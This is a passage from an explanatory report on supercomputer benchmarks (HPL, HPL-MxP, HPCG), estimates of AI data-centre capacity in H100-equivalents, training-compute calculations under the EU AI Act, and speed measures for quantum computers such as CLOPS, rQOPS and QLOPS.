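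El Capitan's score of 16.7 exaFLOP/s thus includes credit for FP64 work that it did at lower precision. Its peak FP64 speed is only 2.821 exaFLOP/s. The machine solves this kind of problem 9.2 times as fast as it would at its HPL speed. Dongarra and Luszczek say that the unit is not the traditional FLOP/s.

A scientist can't count on the same gain. In HPL, the machine reorders the equations as it goes to stop rounding errors from growing. HPL-MxP uses a specially constructed grid that doesn't need this reordering. When Dongarra and Luszczek skipped the reordering on ordinary random grids, even in FP64, the errors grew by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

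### Why people call HPL-MxP an AI benchmark

HPL-MxP, originally named HPL-AI, tests whether a whole supercomputer can use its fast 16-bit matrix units on one problem. The benchmark's connection to AI is this hardware, which chip makers added mainly for neural networks. It does not train or run a neural network itself. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1* (2025) describes mixed-precision calculations as "crucial for AI and scientific simulation".

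Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* says that HPL-MxP approximates the mathematics of AI training. This is fair for the arithmetic, since both consist mostly of multiplying dense matrices in short number formats. But a training run also has to load text or images and combine the adjustments from thousands of chips at every step, and it doesn't need an answer accurate to 64 bits. HPL-MxP is a better rough guide than HPL to which machine would train a network faster, but it can't predict how long the training would take.

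The number format also causes a problem within the ranking. The rules did not say how to treat 8-bit arithmetic until a Japanese institute, AIST, ran the benchmark on its ABCI 3.0 machine in both 16 and 8 bits. Lockwood reports that the machine then held both sixth and tenth place at once.

### Why LineShine falls from first to fourth

LineShine does all its arithmetic on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. The other four machines above 1 exaFLOP/s on HPL do most of theirs on GPUs or similar accelerators. LineShine's HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times its HPL score, a modest gain that TOP500 attributes to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

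The chips' specifications support this. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes experiments on LineShine and on another Chinese supercomputer, which uses GPUs. It lists these peak speeds per chip, in teraFLOP/s.

| Format | LineShine's LX2 processor | GPU in the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 | 32.7 |
| FP32 | 120.6 | 65.5 |
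| FP16 | about 241, if it doubles again | 470 |

The LX2 is nearly twice as fast as the GPU in FP64 but probably only half as fast in FP16. Going from FP64 to FP16 makes the GPU 14 times as fast, while it would make the LX2 four times as fast, close to the 3.6 times that LineShine achieved.

LineShine uses only CPUs, but they have special hardware for matrices. According to *Matrix-PIC* (2026), each core of the LX2 has a matrix unit with about four times the theoretical FP64 speed of its ordinary vector unit. The designers gave that unit a lot of FP64 capacity, whereas El Capitan's chips have relatively more capacity for short formats. Fugaku, another CPU-only machine, had a similar result. Dongarra and Luszczek report that it reached 1 exaFLOP/s on the mixed-precision test and slightly over 0.4 on HPL, a gain of less than 2.5 times.

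A machine with weak FP64 arithmetic will have a large gain, so the size of the gain does not measure speed. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, had the largest gain on the June 2026 list, at 24.4 times, but its HPL-MxP score in November 2025 was 3.3 exaFLOP/s, less than half of LineShine's.

### What the list leaves out

The list has large gaps because owners have to submit their own results. Lockwood writes that China had stopped submitting by 2025 and that AI and cloud companies "never really started". The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois as owners that run the test but keep the results to themselves.

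LineShine appeared on the TOP500 in June 2026, but the list still includes no other big system from China. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of steel in nuclear reactors, used two that are missing from the top of the list: Tianhe-3, with an FP64 peak of 1.6 exaFLOP/s, and New Sunway, with 1.5. If they ran HPL at 80% of peak, as LineShine did, they would score about 1.3 and 1.2 exaFLOP/s and rank between Frontier and Aurora. The list has 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), but these totals can't be used to compare the two countries' computing power because they count only submitted systems.

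Private AI clusters are the largest omission, because the biggest AI data centres each contain the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100 chips. A few are on the list, such as Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with H100s that ranks seventh on HPL. Most owners have little to gain from running HPL, which occupies the whole machine for hours and calculates in a number format their customers hardly use. In *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, Stokel-Walker (2026) calls running it a distraction for such clusters.

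Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list were new, the fewest since the list began. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the combined HPL speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s. The largest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, ranked twelfth.

ITPro reports that the organisers attribute this to AI companies buying the hardware, not to a slowdown in technology. Memory and other components have become hard to obtain. Five American cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, much of it in very large clusters. The organisers describe this as a shift from "capability systems", which use a whole machine for one hard problem, to "capacity systems", which run many jobs at once.

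The explanation is plausible but can't account for the whole decline. TOP500 (2020) already reported the smallest number of new entries since 1993, two years before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2025, when the list had 45 newcomers, Erich Strohmaier, one of its founders, said that the organisers had no proof of why growth had slowed. The further fall to 27 fits the theory of a hardware shortage. Lockwood also supports the theory, reporting that supercomputing centres could not get Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, in volume until the AI companies' orders had been filled.

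### The case for and against HPL

The best reason to keep HPL is that no other test has such a long record. LineShine is about 2 million times as fast as ASCI Red was in June 1997, so the top speed doubled about every 17 months for 29 years. The combined speed of the list grew from 2.43 exaFLOP/s in November 2020 to 19.57 six years later, doubling about every two years. Nobody could work out such trends from advertised peaks, because makers have changed the number formats they advertise. HPL also checks that its answer is right, and it helps find faults in new machines.

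Missing machines make the list a less reliable record. Jack Dongarra, another founder of the list and a co-author of the HPL-MxP paper, told the South China Morning Post that the absence of Chinese systems changes the historical information the list provides (Chik, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*).

Lockwood's main objection is that memory limits most scientific programs, so a machine can be better for science and still rank lower. Blackwell systems do better on HPCG than on HPL because they have faster memory. Lockwood also cites a tsunami warning system that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing research. On El Capitan's hardware, the program that finished soonest ran at 5.2% of peak, while one that took longer ran at 5.5%, so choosing the program with more FLOP/s would have delayed the answer. Lockwood works for a data storage company and so has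 a professional interest in measures other than arithmetic, but these examples hold regardless.

TOP500's rules for HPL also exclude some good methods, such as the Ozaki scheme, which builds FP64 products out of many low-precision multiplications. On AI chips, this scheme can reach the same accuracy faster than the FP64 circuits. Allowing it would make the scores a better measure of how fast a machine can get a 64-bit answer, but part of any increase would come from the change in method, so new scores wouldn't be directly comparable with earlier ones.

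JUPITER reached 1.000 exaFLOP/s using all 5,884 of its nodes, but Lockwood doubts that any normal job will find every node working. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026) reports that Argonne made no more full runs on Aurora after November 2024 because it needed the machine for research.

These objections are strong arguments against using HPL to measure how useful a machine is, but much weaker arguments against keeping it as a historical series. The organisers have some freedom to separate these two uses because the list is moving from its founders to SIGHPC, the supercomputing group of the Association for Computing Machinery.

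### Choosing a benchmark

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether El Capitan or Aurora would be faster for a sparse simulation.

1. Pick the test with the same kind of arithmetic as the task. Here this is HPCG, where El Capitan has 17.41 petaFLOP/s and Aurora 5.61, a ratio of 3.1. HPL would have given 1.8.
2. Check how much of each machine took part. Aurora ran HPCG on 4,096 nodes but HPL on 9,234. If its speed grew in proportion, 9,234 nodes would reach about 12.7 petaFLOP/s, and the ratio would fall to 1.4.
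3. Check the date and the software. Aurora's HPL-MxP score rose from 10.6 to 11.64 exaFLOP/s between May and November 2024 with only 3% more nodes, so an early score can understate a machine.
4. State the result with its conditions. El Capitan is probably about 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, assuming that Aurora's speed scales with its nodes. The laboratory should time its own program before spending money on the basis of that figure.

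For other common questions, the table gives the benchmark to use and the one most likely to mislead.

| Question | Benchmark that answers it | Benchmark that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are supercomputers than in 1997? | HPL | HPL-MxP, because its score credits short arithmetic as FP64 |
| How fast will a machine run a simulation with sparse equations? | HPCG, as a low estimate | HPL, which can be 100 times too high |
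| How fast can it solve dense equations to FP64 accuracy? | HPL, or HPL-MxP if the equations tolerate short formats | HPCG, which is far too low |
| Which of two supercomputers is likely to train a neural network faster? | HPL-MxP, as a rough guide | HPL, which puts LineShine ahead of El Capitan |
| How long will a particular training run take? | None; time a short part of the run | HPL-MxP, despite its former name |
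| Who has the most AI computing capacity? | None; count the chips | HPL, because most AI data centres don't submit results |

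## AI data centres: from chip counts to training runs

Because few owners of large AI data centres submit HPL results, outsiders estimate the speed of a site from its chips or its power supply, and usually express it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines the unit as follows:

H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

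The divisor is the H100's dense FP8 speed, which is its speed on 8-bit numbers without skipping zeros. The organisation chose 8 bits because it believes most training runs for leading models use dense FP8.

### Estimating a site from its chips

The calculation is short when the owner has disclosed its chips, as SpaceX has for Colossus 2. This data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to the company's AI division, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which lists about 110,000 GB200 processors, then 110,000 GB300s, then at least 220,000 more GB300s. Both types are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

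1. Find the dense FP8 speed of one chip. Nvidia lists a rack of 72 GB200 chips at 720 petaFLOP/s, or 10 per chip. That figure credits skipped zeros, so the dense speed is 5 petaFLOP/s. The GB300 has the same FP8 speed.
2. Divide by the H100's 1.979 petaFLOP/s. Each chip equals 2.53 H100s.
3. Multiply by the 440,000 chips, which gives 1.112 million H100-equivalents.

A count of GB200s can be misread by a factor of two, because Nvidia also uses the name for a module with two GPUs. Epoch AI finds that companies usually mean single GPUs. The filing supports this, as it gives 220 megawatts for the 110,000 GB300s, or 2,000 watts each. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts one GPU of this type at 1,400 watts, so 2,000 watts would be enough for one GPU and its share of the server, but not for two GPUs.

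### Estimating a site from its power supply

Most owners don't publish chip counts, so the estimate has to start from electricity:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

IT power is the power used by servers, network equipment and storage, excluding cooling. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates IT power by multiplying the AI chips' own power by 1.74, which accounts for the rest of the IT equipment. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold about 57,500 of these chips at 1,000 watts each (100 million ÷ 1,740).

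The power figure may itself be an estimate, based on permits for backup generators or on cooling equipment visible in satellite images. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model predicted 210.5 megawatts of cooling from these measurements. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

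The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. An early estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The organisation now thinks its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates 500,000 H100-equivalents, the true number could therefore easily be 360,000 or 700,000, and a wrong guess about the type of chip could add to the error. When the owner hasn't disclosed the type, the researchers infer it from what the company bought a quarter earlier.

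### The two largest sites

In November 2026 the two largest sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together had the equivalent of about 2.12 million H100s, according to ITPro, which took the figure from Epoch AI's data. Stargate Abilene is a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. The 96 sites in the data had the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s in total. A later Epoch AI update raises Colossus 2 to 1.475 million, which brings the two largest sites to about 2.49 million. The comparisons below use the November figure.

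Some of that capacity is assumed. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings and gave no date for the others. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) counts all eight from November 1, based on how long earlier buildings took. The last two account for about 255,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of the two-site total. Estimates for other sites have also changed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut in the planned size of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, after an industry expert explained that some of its buildings were not for AI.

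Epoch AI estimates that its data on the 96 sites covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 79%. The world total would then be about 34 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 to 53 million.

Other inventories can give very different totals. *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, counts only 100,128 Blackwell chips of the GB200 and GB300 types as deployed, fewer than a quarter of the number SpaceX reports for Colossus 2 alone. The two inventories evidently cover different sets of sites. The index also counts 1.66 million of these chips as announced, so a total that includes announcements could be many times the number running.

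Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The top HPL score doubled about every 17 months between 1997 and 2026. AI sites have grown faster partly because AI companies are building much larger sites than national laboratories can afford.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The GB200 and GB300 chips both count as 2.53 H100s, but they differ in some respects. The dense, per-GPU speeds below are calculated from Nvidia's figures for whole racks.

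| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| FP4, petaFLOP/s | none | 10 | 15 |
| FP8, petaFLOP/s | 1.98 | 5 | 5 |
| INT8, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 5,000 | 333 at most |
| FP64, teraFLOP/s | 67 | 40 | 1.4 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 186 | 278 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 8 |

Compared with the GB200, the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast in FP4, a format that suits running models, and about a thirtieth as fast in FP64. In INT8 it is slower than an H100. Replacing GB200s with GB300s would not increase a data centre's total in H100-equivalents, although the new chips could serve larger models and longer conversations.

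H100-equivalent counts don't track memory bandwidth either. An H200 counts as one H100, although its memory is 43% faster. A Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100s and has 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or about 3.2 per H100-equivalent, which is slightly less than a real H100 has. When memory bandwidth limits speed, a Blackwell site would therefore generate text a little more slowly than the equivalent number of H100s.

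Links between chips matter most for large jobs. The 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack exchange data at a total of 130 terabytes a second, or about 1.8 per GPU, but each GPU's connection to the rest of the building carries 0.1 terabytes a second. The same number of H100-equivalents can therefore be much better or worse at one big training run, depending on how the builder connected the racks. Golden and colleagues show how much accelerator designs differ. For the same peak FLOP/s, Cerebras's wafer-sized processor would use 54% as much power as H100s, and AMD's MI300 would use 81%. Holding a model with 70 billion weights takes between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the type, and the more accelerators a model needs, the more time they spend exchanging data.

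A single job may not be able to use all of a site's computing power. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor all use Colossus 2.

### Two data centres against LineShine

At the H100's dense 16-bit speed of 989.5 teraFLOP/s, the November figure of 2.12 million H100s would reach 2.1 zettaFLOP/s. LineShine's HPL score on the TOP500 list is 2.198 exaFLOP/s, so the two sites appear to be about 950 times as fast as LineShine.

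That divides a 16-bit specification by a 64-bit measurement. Using the H100's FP64 peak of 67 teraFLOP/s would match the number formats and give 142 exaFLOP/s, a ratio of about 65, but it would overstate the two sites' FP64 speed. The sites contain Blackwell chips, which were converted to H100s by their FP8 speed and have less FP64 circuitry than the equivalent number of H100s.

Colossus 2 has about 110,000 GB200s and 330,000 GB300s. Abilene has about 50,400 chips per building, and Epoch AI lists GB300s in the third and fourth buildings. If the later buildings match those two, the site has about 100,800 GB200s and 302,400 GB300s. At 40 teraFLOP/s per GB200 and 1.4 per GB300, the two sites would have a combined FP64 peak of about 9.3 exaFLOP/s, about 3.4 times LineShine's 2.736 exaFLOP/s.

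A 16-bit comparison should also account for LineShine's higher speed in shorter formats. Its 45,360 processors would reach about 10.9 exaFLOP/s in FP16 if their speed doubles again from FP32 to FP16, which would make the ratio about 190.

| Two AI sites | LineShine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak | HPL score, FP64 | 950 |
| FP64 peak of 2.12 million H100s | HPL score, FP64 | 65 |
| FP16 peak | FP16 peak, estimated | 190 |
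| FP64 peak of the chips installed | FP64 peak | 3.4 |

The last two rows give the fair comparisons. The figure of 190 is a reasonable first estimate for training neural networks, and 3.4 is one for simulations that need 64-bit precision. Both figures compare peak speeds. LineShine reached 80% of its peak on a single problem, but nobody has published an HPL result for either AI site, and the two sites are located in different states.

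Much of the 190-fold difference in FP16 peak comes from the size of the AI sites. The two sites had about 1,770 megawatts of IT power in November, some 42 times the 42.2 megawatts that LineShine draws, according to TOP500. Per megawatt, their peak is about 4.6 times LineShine's in FP16 but only about a twelfth of LineShine's in FP64.

### A claim of 16 zettaFLOPS

Oracle (2025) announced a cluster design called Zettascale10 with "up to an unprecedented 16 zettaFLOPS of peak performance". The press release does not specify the number format, but it says the first clusters will have up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs. That works out to 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which can be checked against a datasheet to identify the format.

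heise online's *Zettascale10*, a report on the German technology news site, identifies the format as FP4. There is a second inflation, which that report doesn't mention. Nvidia's GB300 reaches 20 petaFLOP/s in FP4 only with credit for skipped zeros, and 15 without. The GB200 reaches 20 and 10. Oracle's figure is therefore a sparse FP4 peak, and the same 800,000 GPUs have these other speeds:

| Format | If all are GB200 | If all are GB300 |
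|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 16 zettaFLOP/s | 16 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP4, dense | 8 zettaFLOP/s | 12 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP8, dense | 4 zettaFLOP/s | 4 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP16, dense | 2 zettaFLOP/s | 2 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP64 | 32 exaFLOP/s | 1.1 exaFLOP/s |

heise online converts the claim to 32 exaFLOP/s in FP64 and concludes that the cluster would still be the world's fastest supercomputer by a wide margin. That holds for GB200s. With GB300s, the FP64 peak would be about half of LineShine's measured speed.

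The advertised "up to" figure is also a maximum. Oracle said it was deploying the design at its flagship Abilene site, where Epoch AI's estimate for November 2026 is about 403,000 chips and 2.02 zettaFLOP/s in FP8. That computing power is about an eighth of the advertised figure.

Some announcements state their number formats. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei claimed 1 zettaFLOP/s in FP4 and 524 exaFLOP/s in FP8 for its planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster. Oracle's headline figure is 16 times Huawei's, but the ratio is less than 8 when both systems are compared in FP8. In that format, Huawei's 524,288 processors would equal about 265,000 H100s, or about half an H100 each. Lockwood lists a peak of 12.6 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for Google's new TPU 8t AI chip, so 134,000 of them would reach 1.69 zettaFLOP/s. Without an FP8 figure, that total can't be converted to H100-equivalents.

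### From peak speed to delivered speed

A training run gets only part of the peak. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, the operations that the model needs divided by the operations the chips could have done in the same time:

utilisation = operations needed ÷ (chips × peak speed × time)

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion weights, the largest in the family, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which could have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations at their peak 16-bit speed. Utilisation over the whole job was therefore about 35%. Meta gives 38% to 43% for the periods when training was running normally, and interruptions probably explain most of the difference.

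DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar figure in 2025 for its V3 model, trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The figure is 44% if all the products in the attention step count as useful work, and 39% if the unnecessary ones are left out. About half are unnecessary, because each token needs to be compared only with earlier tokens.

Both companies calculated utilisation by dividing by the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, and its utilisation would be only about 20% if measured against the FP8 peak. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use the FP8 peak, so combining them with a utilisation figure based on the 16-bit peak makes a machine look twice as fast as it is.

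Utilisation falls when chips have to wait. After each step, the chips combine the adjustments that each has calculated, and all of them wait for the slowest. If a step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic at 60% of peak and then 3 seconds of waiting, utilisation falls to 46%. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends running the same model on 256, 1,024 and 4,096 chips and recording how many tokens each chip processes per second, which shows how much communication slows the chips. Slow storage can also delay the loading of training data.

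Failures become frequent on large clusters. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. After each interruption, training restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. Meta still kept the job training more than 90% of the time, but a larger cluster would need much faster recovery to match that. Google Cloud uses the term "goodput" for the rate of work that advances the model, excluding time lost to hardware faults, network stalls and recovery.

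The design of the model also affects utilisation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B splits its attention calculations into pieces 64 numbers wide, while Google's TPUs multiply in grids 256 wide, so the chips spend part of their time multiplying zeros used as padding. Google Cloud concludes that this model is a poor test of TPUs. The mismatch is real, but Google Cloud sells TPUs and benefits from that conclusion, and a buyer who needs this model would still lose computing capacity to the padding.

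A chip with higher utilisation isn't necessarily faster. In an example with invented numbers, Google Cloud compares two chips with peaks of 2,500 and 2,000 teraFLOP/s. Both reach 1,800 teraFLOP/s in a test of matrix multiplication, so they are equally fast, but the first has a utilisation of 72% and the second 90%.

Power consumption is an even worse guide to utilisation. Epoch AI puts the average draw of large AI sites at 60% to 80% of their power capacity, but this doesn't mean they use that share of their computing capacity. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs draw 45% to 60% of their rated power while generating text, a task that can leave almost all of the arithmetic units idle.

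### MLPerf results

The MLPerf benchmarks, from MLCommons, are the closest equivalent to HPL for AI hardware. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. MLPerf Inference measures how many requests a system can answer, and some of its tests also require replies within a time limit. In the "closed" division, every entrant runs the same model, so differences come from the hardware and software. The "open" division allows other models and methods, so its results are not directly comparable.

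The training test ends only when the model reaches a target quality, so an entrant can't win by using number formats so short that the model stops learning. Peak figures include no such check. The test result is a time, so converting it into FLOP/s requires knowing how many operations the run took.

The tests are also small compared with the largest sites. The cloud company CoreWeave submitted training results in June 2026 from 8,192 GB300 chips, according to Air Street Press. That is about 20,700 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of the latest estimate for Colossus 2. The result can show how well a cluster of that size works, but a run on a hundred times as many chips would have more failures and need more communication between chips. Companies also choose whether to enter, pick which tests to run and tune their software for those tests, so the scores are best read as what experts can get from a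 machine.

### From speed to total operations

Training compute follows from the delivered speed:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

To find how long 10^26 operations would take on 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation:

1. Multiply 100,000 by the dense 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14, which gives 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second.
2. Take 35% of that, or 3.46 × 10^19.
3. Divide 10^26 by the result. The run takes 2.89 million seconds, or about 33 days.

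| Hardware | Peak speed | Utilisation | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 98.9 exaFLOP/s, FP16 | 35% | 33 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 98.9 exaFLOP/s, FP16 | 50% | 23 days |
| Colossus 2, latest estimate | 1.46 zettaFLOP/s, FP16 | 35% | 2.3 days |
| One laptop NPU | 40 TOPS, probably INT8 | 100% | 79,000 years |

The figure for Colossus 2 is a lower limit. It assumes that one job gets the whole site and that utilisation stays the same on many times more chips.

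The laptop figure is only notional because it assumes that the NPU is always busy. Tests of similar chips found utilisation of 1% to 16%, and at 12% the time would be about 660,000 years. The laptop also couldn't run the job, because a model trained with 10^26 operations would probably have hundreds of billions of weights, and 16 gigabytes of memory can't hold even 70 billion at 8 bits each. NPU software is also generally for running models, not training them. In arithmetic alone, it would take about 865,000 of these NPUs at full speed to match the 100,000 H100s.

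### How the European Commission counts

Developers sometimes have a legal reason to do this calculation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to count those operations.

The total covers computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training text or images produced by another model). Counting only the main run can therefore give too low a figure.

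The guidelines accept two methods. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the time, the peak speed and the average utilisation, as above. Or it can use the model's design to count the operations that training requires, usually approximated as six per weight per token. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, and the developer has to record its assumptions.

For the main run of Meta's 405-billion-weight model, the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation, the middle of Meta's range. That is 16% more and within the 30% margin. Leaving out utilisation would give 1.1 × 10^26, almost three times too much, and also using the FP8 peak would double that figure. A wrong utilisation figure can exceed the margin on its own. A developer that assumed 35% when its chips averaged 50% would have done 43% more computation than it reported.

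## Quantum computers: counting operations per second

A quantum computer has no FLOP/s rating because its elementary step, the gate, is not a calculation on two numbers. Companies and researchers publish other speed figures, some for whole runs of a program and others for single error-corrected steps, so two figures for the same machine can differ by many orders of magnitude. Comparing a quantum computer with a classical (ordinary) computer requires choosing a task, counting the steps each machine needs for it, and dividing each count by that machine's speed.

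### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, described by two numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2^n. A gate acts on only one or two qubits but can change all the amplitudes.

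Measuring n qubits gives only n ordinary bits. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) traces this limit to a theorem from 1973. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to count each gate as 2^n calculations, which would credit a 60-qubit chip with 10^18 operations in every step. A quantum algorithm helps only if its gates make the right answer likely to appear in the measured bits, and researchers know how to do that for a limited set of problems.

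A quantum program is a circuit, a sequence of gates that usually ends with a measurement. Gates on different qubits can run at the same time, and a group of simultaneous gates is called a layer. Because the results are random, users normally run the same circuit thousands of times.

### Noise and error correction

In *Benchmarking fault-tolerant quantum computing hardware via QLOPS*, Kong, Zhang and Chen (2025) put the error rate of a two-qubit gate on Google's Willow chip at about one in 500. At that rate, a circuit of 1,000 such gates would run without an error 14% of the time, and one of 7,500 gates would do so about three times in 10 million runs.

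IBM nevertheless reports accurate results from circuits of more than 7,500 gates on its Nighthawk r2 processor. IBM uses error mitigation, in which users run a circuit many times with different amounts of added noise and estimate what the average result would have been without noise. This takes extra runs and doesn't make any single run reliable.

Error correction encodes one logical qubit in many physical ones. The quantum computer repeatedly measures some of the physical qubits, and an ordinary computer, called the decoder, uses the measurements to work out which errors occurred. In the surface code, a widely used scheme, a logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits, where d is the code distance. A larger d makes errors rarer, provided the physical error rate is below a threshold of about 1%. Google has shown this drop in errors on its Willow chip, which uses superconducting circuits.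 *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (Menssen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such results with neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place.

This protection makes operations much slower. At distance 25, a logical qubit needs 1,249 physical qubits, and a logical operation normally needs 25 rounds of measurement. At one microsecond per round, the operation takes 25 microseconds, about 600 times as long as a two-qubit gate on Willow. Some gates, such as the T gate and the three-qubit Toffoli gate, also use up specially prepared qubits called magic states, which a separate part of the chip, called a factory, makes.

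### Layers and circuits per second

IBM's *Driving quantum performance* (2021) introduced CLOPS, or circuit layer operations per second, and reported a score of 1,400 for the company's fastest systems. *Scale, Quality, and Speed* (Wack, Paik and colleagues, 2021) proposed CLOPS as a measure of speed, to be used with the number of qubits for scale and a separate test for quality. The benchmark runs layers of random circuits whose settings change during the test, and it includes the time ordinary computers need to prepare each circuit.

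Wack (2026) reports in *CLOPS* that this preparation often took most of the time, so an early score may reflect the software more than the chip. Wack's new version of the benchmark uses layers that span the whole processor and match its wiring. It gives different values from the old version on the same hardware, and Wack warns against plotting the two together.

IBM's preferred measure is now the maximum number of circuits per second:

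circuits per second = 1 ÷ (gate time + preparation time + measurement time + delay between runs)

The circuit in this formula applies one simple gate to every qubit, so the result is an upper limit. Nighthawk r2 can run more than 100,000 circuits a second, or one every 10 microseconds, while IBM's Heron processors run about 4,000, or one every 250 microseconds. Heron waits hundreds of microseconds between runs for its qubits to return to their starting state. Nighthawk r2 connects each qubit to a cold part of the chip that resets it, which cuts the wait to as little as one microsecond.

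Longer circuits benefit less. If the gates in a circuit take 10 microseconds on both chips, a run takes 20 microseconds on Nighthawk r2 and 260 on Heron, so Nighthawk's speed advantage falls from 25 times to 13. IBM measured similarly reduced gains in its tests, of up to 10 times on one set of circuits and 12 times on a simulation of neutron scattering.

IBM's *How to measure the performance of a quantum computer* explains that CLOPS is difficult to calculate from published specifications, which makes it hard to compare different makers' machines. That is a fair reason to prefer the simpler measure, although the new chip also gains most on that measure.

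### Counting reliable operations

IBM also publishes a count of "qubit operations", the number of two-qubit gates a machine can run before errors overwhelm the result. This is an amount, like a FLOP, not a speed, so a slow machine could have a higher count than a fast one.

*Beyond NISQ* (Preskill, 2025) describes a "megaquop machine" that could run a million reliable operations, for example 10,000 layers on 100 logical qubits. It would need an error rate of roughly one in a million per logical gate. *Using Azure Quantum Resource Estimator for Assessing Performance* (van Dam, Mykhailova and Soeken, 2023) estimates that beating classical computers on practical problems takes at least 10^12 gates. That is about 130 million times IBM's 7,500, and this ratio understates the gap because IBM's figure relies on error mitigation.

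### rQOPS and QLOPS

Microsoft's *Reliable Quantum Operations Per Second* defines a speed for machines with error correction:

rQOPS = number of logical qubits × logical clock rate

The clock rate is the number of logical steps per second. An rQOPS figure needs a stated error rate, because a smaller code distance speeds up the clock but makes errors more frequent. Van Dam and colleagues expect useful machines to reach between 10^2 and 10^9 rQOPS. Running 10^12 gates in a million seconds (about 12 days) would take at least 10^6 rQOPS.

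Kong and colleagues object that rQOPS leaves out the decoder. They propose QLOPS, or quantum logical operations per second, which for the surface code is:

QLOPS = number of logical qubits ÷ (decoding delay + d × time per round)

The decoder can limit a quantum computer's speed more than the quantum chip does. At distance 27 and Willow's current speeds, 27 rounds take 23 microseconds, but decoding took Kong and colleagues about 222 microseconds on an ordinary server processor. A logical operation would therefore take about 246 microseconds, rounded up to a whole number of rounds, so ignoring decoding would overstate operations per second more than tenfold. A faster decoder would close much of that gap.

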